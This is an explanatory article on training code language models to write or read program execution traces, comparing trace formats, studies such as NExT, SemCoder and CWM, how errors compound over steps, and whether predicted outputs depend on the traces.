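Rewarding a model for its final answer leaves it to find the steps itself. Researchers can also teach it the steps by running programs, recording their execution and training the model to write out the records. An interpreter produces the recorded states, so they are correct, and a model that learns from enough of them should describe runs more accurately. Most studies test this only indirectly, by measuring how many more outputs the model gets right, but its accuracy on outputs can improve more than its accuracy on the intermediate states.

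### From a run to a training example

The pipelines share four steps:

1. Collect programs and find inputs for them. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues gathered about 300,000 Python functions. A language model and a fuzzer (a tool that generates inputs automatically) supplied the inputs, for more than 1.5 million runs in total.
2. Run the programs under a tracer and discard bad runs. The pipeline in *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which covers 14 programming languages, runs each file three times with the same random seed. It drops about 75% of the files because their traces are empty or inconsistent, which leaves 1.3 million pairs of program and trace.
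3. Turn each record into text.
4. Train the model to predict that text, one token at a time, from the program.

Recorded traces omit parts of a program's execution. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' tracer follows calls to functions in the same file but doesn't enter imported modules. The traces used to train Meta's Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), omit global variables and anything the program does outside itself. A model can learn from such data what a library call returns, but not how the library computes it.

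Tang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that imitation training never checks the program state itself. It penalises an unexpected comma as much as an equally unexpected value of `total`.

### One run in four formats

The formats are easiest to compare on one program, the earlier function `g`:

```python
1  def g(nums):
2      total = 10
3      for n in nums:
4          if n % 2 == 0:
5              total -= n
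6          else:
7              total += n
8      return total
```

For the input [3, 4] it returns 9. The simplest format gives every variable after every line:

```
line 2   nums=[3, 4]  total=10
line 3   nums=[3, 4]  total=10  n=3
line 4   nums=[3, 4]  total=10  n=3
line 7   nums=[3, 4]  total=13  n=3
line 3   nums=[3, 4]  total=13  n=4
line 4   nums=[3, 4]  total=13  n=4
line 5   nums=[3, 4]  total=9   n=4
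line 3   nums=[3, 4]  total=9   n=4
line 8   returns 9
```

Most of that is copying. A shorter format gives only the variables that change:

```
line 2   total=10
line 3   n=3
line 4
line 7   total=13
line 3   n=4
line 4
line 5   total=9
line 3
line 8   returns 9
```

The model now has to look back for any value that hasn't changed recently. With an overwritten scratchpad, it can't look back at all. It sees the program and one state, writes the next state, and starts again from that:

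```
reads    next line 5   nums=[3, 4]  total=13  n=4  pass=2
writes   next line 3   nums=[3, 4]  total=9   n=4  pass=2
```

The text does not grow with the length of the run, but the state has to include the position in the loop, which the model can infer from the history in the other formats.

The last format is ordinary prose, such as "`total` starts at 10. 3 is odd, so `total` becomes 13. 4 is even, so `total` drops to 9, and the function returns 9." It resembles the explanations that users read, and it can skip dull steps or include a loop's purpose. It is also the only one of the four formats in which a language model usually writes the training text, so that text can contain the model's mistakes.

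### CodeExecutor, NExT and SemCoder

*Code Execution with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) introduced CodeExecutor, a model that learned to predict execution traces by training on increasingly difficult programs. Its developers tested it on executing code, and also on searching for and writing code.

In *NEXT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024), the model read the trace instead of writing it. It received a buggy program with comments beside each line showing the changed values, such as `# (3) total=13`, and had to explain the bug and repair it. About 95% of the repair problems fitted into 2,000 tokens in this format, compared with 60% when the trace gave the full state line by line.

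For training, Google's PaLM 2-L wrote 32 explanations with repairs for each hard problem. Ni and colleagues kept the responses whose repair passed the tests, trained the model on them, and repeated this for ten rounds. The filter ignored the explanation, as a reward for the final answer does. The share of problems repaired at the first attempt still rose from 23.2% to 49.3%, and human raters found that the explanations improved too. These are their ratings of how well each model explained 104 bugs:

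| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 27 | 24 | 53 |
| PaLM 2-L after training | 48 | 24 | 32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 26 | 35 |

This is good evidence that training made the explanations more accurate, although nearly a third were still wrong when the prompt included the true trace. Before training, the model sometimes mentioned errors that weren't in the trace.

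The model seems to have learned to read traces rather than to simulate programs. When Ni and colleagues removed the traces at test time, it repaired 40.8% of the programs, while a version trained without traces repaired 44.1%. That version's explanations also helped smaller models more.

*SemCoder* (2024) trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on "monologues" written by GPT-4o-mini. Forward monologues describe a program's execution line by line, and backward ones reason from an output to the inputs that could have produced it. The developers tested the model on output prediction and code writing. The best evidence on its steps comes from Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, whose experts found its explanations sounder than those of most small models. Nobody labelled the base model's explanations, so this doesn't show that the training improved them.

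Tang and colleagues' results do allow a before-and-after comparison, because they include versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B tuned with the SemCoder method and with CodeI/O, whose developers checked only the final answers of the training explanations. These are the scores on REval's questions about program runs:

| Training | Coverage | State | Path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6% | 51.7% | 49.7% | 60.3% |
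| CodeI/O | 70.9% | 52.5% | 45.9% | 60.8% |
| SemCoder | 80.8% | 54.7% | 50.7% | 65.3% |

SemCoder improved the model's steps slightly and its outputs somewhat more, while CodeI/O made the model worse at identifying which lines run. According to Tang and colleagues, SemCoder used execution only to check the link between input and output, so its advantage may come from its line-by-line style rather than from more accurate steps.

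Wang, Xie and colleagues compared five trace formats, including those of CodeExecutor, NExT and SemCoder, in *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025). They fine-tuned models on bug repairs with a trace in the prompt, then on other coding data. Compared with the same training without traces, output prediction changed by between −2.4 and +4.0 points for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1. No format was consistently best. They scored predicted outputs, repairs and generated code, so the results don't show whether the models' descriptions of execution changed.

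### Models that write whole traces

Learning to write traces has a much larger effect on steps. After Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the overwritten scratchpad, it predicted the complete next state 96.3% of the time, up from 10.6%. Some of that gain came from learning the format, but accuracy on the variables alone rose from 26.9% to 97.7%. The models they trained to write whole traces also seldom reached a correct output through an incorrect trace.

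The skill transferred little to tasks outside the trace format. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a model on a general mix of coding data, a tenth of it traces, and tested it on ordinary tasks. Its score for writing correct programs rose by less than 2 points on two benchmarks. Its score for predicting outputs, apparently without writing out a trace, rose only from 36.4% to 38.8%.

Meta trained CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, on traces from more than 120 million Python functions and from the tests of over 21,000 software projects. To isolate the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models with and without them. The traces raised output prediction accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%, but did not improve bug fixing in real projects (18.6% without traces and 18.4% with them).

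The team also compared CWM's traces with real runs. On CRUXEval, an average of 96.9% of the states and 96.5% of the lines in a trace matched the real run exactly, and 88.0% of the outputs were correct. The average match rate doesn't measure how many traces were entirely correct, since a 20-state trace with a mistake only in its last state still has 95% of its states right. At least 12% of the traces must have contained a mistake, because they ended in a wrong output.

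CWM predicts 94.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it reasons in ordinary language, using 1,164 tokens on average, and 87.7% when it writes a trace, using 497. Before reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, traces were the better method, at 87.3% against 83.3%. That stage rewarded results, and it raised accuracy by 11 points for ordinary-language reasoning but barely changed it for traces. Anyone can check a trace against a real run, but ordinary-language reasoning is harder to check, and *CWM* gives no comparable figures for the steps in it.

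### Prose written from traces

Training on raw traces alone can damage a model's other abilities. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 15,000 examples. Training on raw traces lowered its average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 56.7% to 36.4%, and one mathematics score fell from 59.5% to 3.1%. Training on the same traces after Qwen3-32B had rewritten them as prose raised the average slightly, from 56.7% to 58.5%.

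Jung and colleagues also had OpenAI's o3 check the intermediate steps of 200 samples that Qwen3-32B wrote from execution traces. It found no errors in 91.5% of them, compared with 73.0% when the same model wrote explanations without a trace, following the CodeI/O method. The difference probably comes from having the trace. In one CodeI/O explanation, the model listed the arrangements of the letters "hrf" incorrectly but still reached the right output. The comparison seems to cover the training examples, though a caption ties it to a test benchmark, so it doesn't establish that the trained model's own steps became more accurate.

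Even when given the true trace, the rewriting model made mistakes in 8.5% of the samples. *Think Like You Execute* (Thakur, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline meant to remove such mistakes automatically. A model extracts the variable names, values and branches from each sentence of an explanation, and the pipeline looks for them in the nearby part of the trace. It also compares the stated input and output with the real ones. For `g`, this should catch "4 is even, so `total` becomes 10". The pipeline rejected about 30% of the samples and kept 54,000.

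The check catches wrong values more reliably than wrong interpretations of them. In the paper's opening example, a program finds the peak of [1, 3, 5, 4, 2] by repeatedly halving the range. The verified explanation compares the middle item, 5, with the 4 after it and says this "shows we're past the peak", but 5 is the peak. Every number in the explanation is right, so a search for values would miss the error.

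Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained on 25,000 of these explanations, predicted 67.0% of LiveCodeBench outputs correctly, up from 46.3%. Granite 3.3 8B rose from 18.3% to 44.9%. Both scores measure only whether the predicted output was correct. Thakur and colleagues attribute the gains to verification, partly because Granite did better with 25,000 examples than with all 54,000 (34.1%). But all the examples had passed the same check, and the smaller set contained only problems that the untrained model had failed, so this comparison shows the value of harder examples.

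Other pipelines check less. CWM's training data include 75 million prose versions of function traces, and the team discarded only those that ended in the wrong output. *The Imitation Game* (2026) describes a way to keep the prose short. A model adds print statements at a few points in accepted solutions, and the explanation is built around the printed values.

### How errors build up

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, the chance of a fully correct 100-step trace is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

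| Steps | 96.3% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 2% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 0.004% | 37% |

This simple formula closely matches the results for Armengol-Estapé and colleagues' overwritten scratchpad. Their language model predicted 96.3% of individual states correctly, and runs averaged 8.3 lines. For a run of that length, the formula gives an accuracy of about 73% (0.963^8.3), and the language model predicted 73.3% of CRUXEval outputs correctly.

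Elsewhere the errors are far from independent. The same kind of model correctly predicted 14,055 consecutive steps of a binary counter. Even a 50% chance of doing that would require about 99.995% accuracy per step, so steps in a repetitive program must be much easier than average.

Strings go the other way. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, gave CWM short programs that apply several string functions in a row. The model got single functions right 95.3% of the time:

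| Functions in a row | Expected if errors were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

With numbers, lists and other types, CWM got every chain of five right, though there were only 10 programs of each type. Rahmani attributes the string errors to tokenization. The separator `-.` is a single token by itself, but the text of `a-.-.b` splits in different places, so the model may fail to find the separator. The traces may also contribute, because Python's string methods run in a single step and a trace shows only what they return, not how they work. Some of Rahmani's rewrites replaced string methods with loops over the characters, and others split up nested expressions. Together they raised CWM's accuracy on CRUXEval from 85.0% to 90.4%.

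Traces of long runs can also exceed the model's output limit. A state and a line of code take about 23 tokens in CWM's format, so a limit of 8,000 tokens allows roughly 350 steps. Rahmani found that 4.1% of CWM's traces of HumanEval programs hit the limit, while 4.5% ended in a wrong answer. The overwritten scratchpad avoids this problem. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also trained a version to jump up to ten lines at a time, which reduced the steps per run from 8.3 to 2.9 but lowered output accuracy on CRUXEval from 73.3% to 60.8%.

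### Whether the output comes from the trace

A model could learn to write convincing traces while getting its outputs some other way. Rahmani tested CWM on programs that shuffle the values of five variables up to 128 times and have no familiar purpose from which to guess the result. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. In most failures, the model miscopied a line, writing a shuffle that wasn't in the program at that point, and the later states followed from the wrong line. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, CWM got 90% of the final states right after 128 shuffles, which implies about 99.9% accuracy per step.

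So for these programs the output did depend on the written trace. The failed traces were invalid but apparently faithful. They would pass a check that each state follows from the line the model wrote, and only a comparison with the real run would reveal their errors.

Ordinary functions leave more room for shortcuts. CWM predicted 87.7% of CRUXEval outputs correctly when it wrote the full trace, but 58.1% when it had to give the return value in the trace format without writing any states. The trace therefore mattered for at least 29.6% of the programs, but the model could have reached the output without it for many of the others. Rahmani also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found that training on traces of human-written functions can lower performance, perhaps because models learn what traces look like instead of how code executes. Planting a false state in the trace of an ordinary function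 would test more directly whether the model relies on the trace.

### Running the code instead

When a program can run, an interpreter gives its output and every state exactly, as reliably at step 14,055 as at step 1. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) studies models that mix reasoning in prose with running code and reading the results. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes the form of the reasoning from what executes it. A model can write a program and then either simulate it or pass it to a real runtime, and only the runtime guarantees the result.

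A model can misdescribe program states or explain code incorrectly when a tool has given it the correct states. Before training, PaLM 2-L explained only 27 of 104 bugs correctly, even though the true trace was in its prompt. The models that rewrote traces for Jung and Thakur also had the true values, and made mistakes in about 9% and up to 30% of cases, respectively. These rates aren't comparable because the standards differ. A model's claims about states are at least easy to check against the tool's record.

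Sometimes a reviewer can't run the code, because there is no input to try or because the code depends on a private service or an old library. Meta's team tried up to 40 past versions of a project when it recorded traces, because older code may not run with the libraries installed for the current version. Running unknown code can also be unsafe. A model that can simulate execution is useful in these cases, and CWM's developers mention tracing code that can't be run as a possible application.

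A recorded trace covers only one input, so claims about all inputs are a different problem. Meta's team tested such claims with 230 Python programs, half of which can run forever. A model that answered "runs forever" also had to supply an input, and scored only if the program was still running on it after five seconds. When they reasoned first, CWM and Qwen3-32B, which didn't have CWM's trace training, both got 94% right. When they answered directly, CWM got 37% and Qwen3-32B 49%, both below the 50% from always answering "terminates".

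Traces from symbolic execution may help more. Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols, such as "any even number", and follows the paths they allow, so one trace can describe many inputs. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports that training on 3,208 such traces took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The gains were all in the model's verdicts. It became better at detecting violations of all five properties in the benchmark, including two that the tracing tool doesn't specifically analyse, though memory safety remained the hardest.
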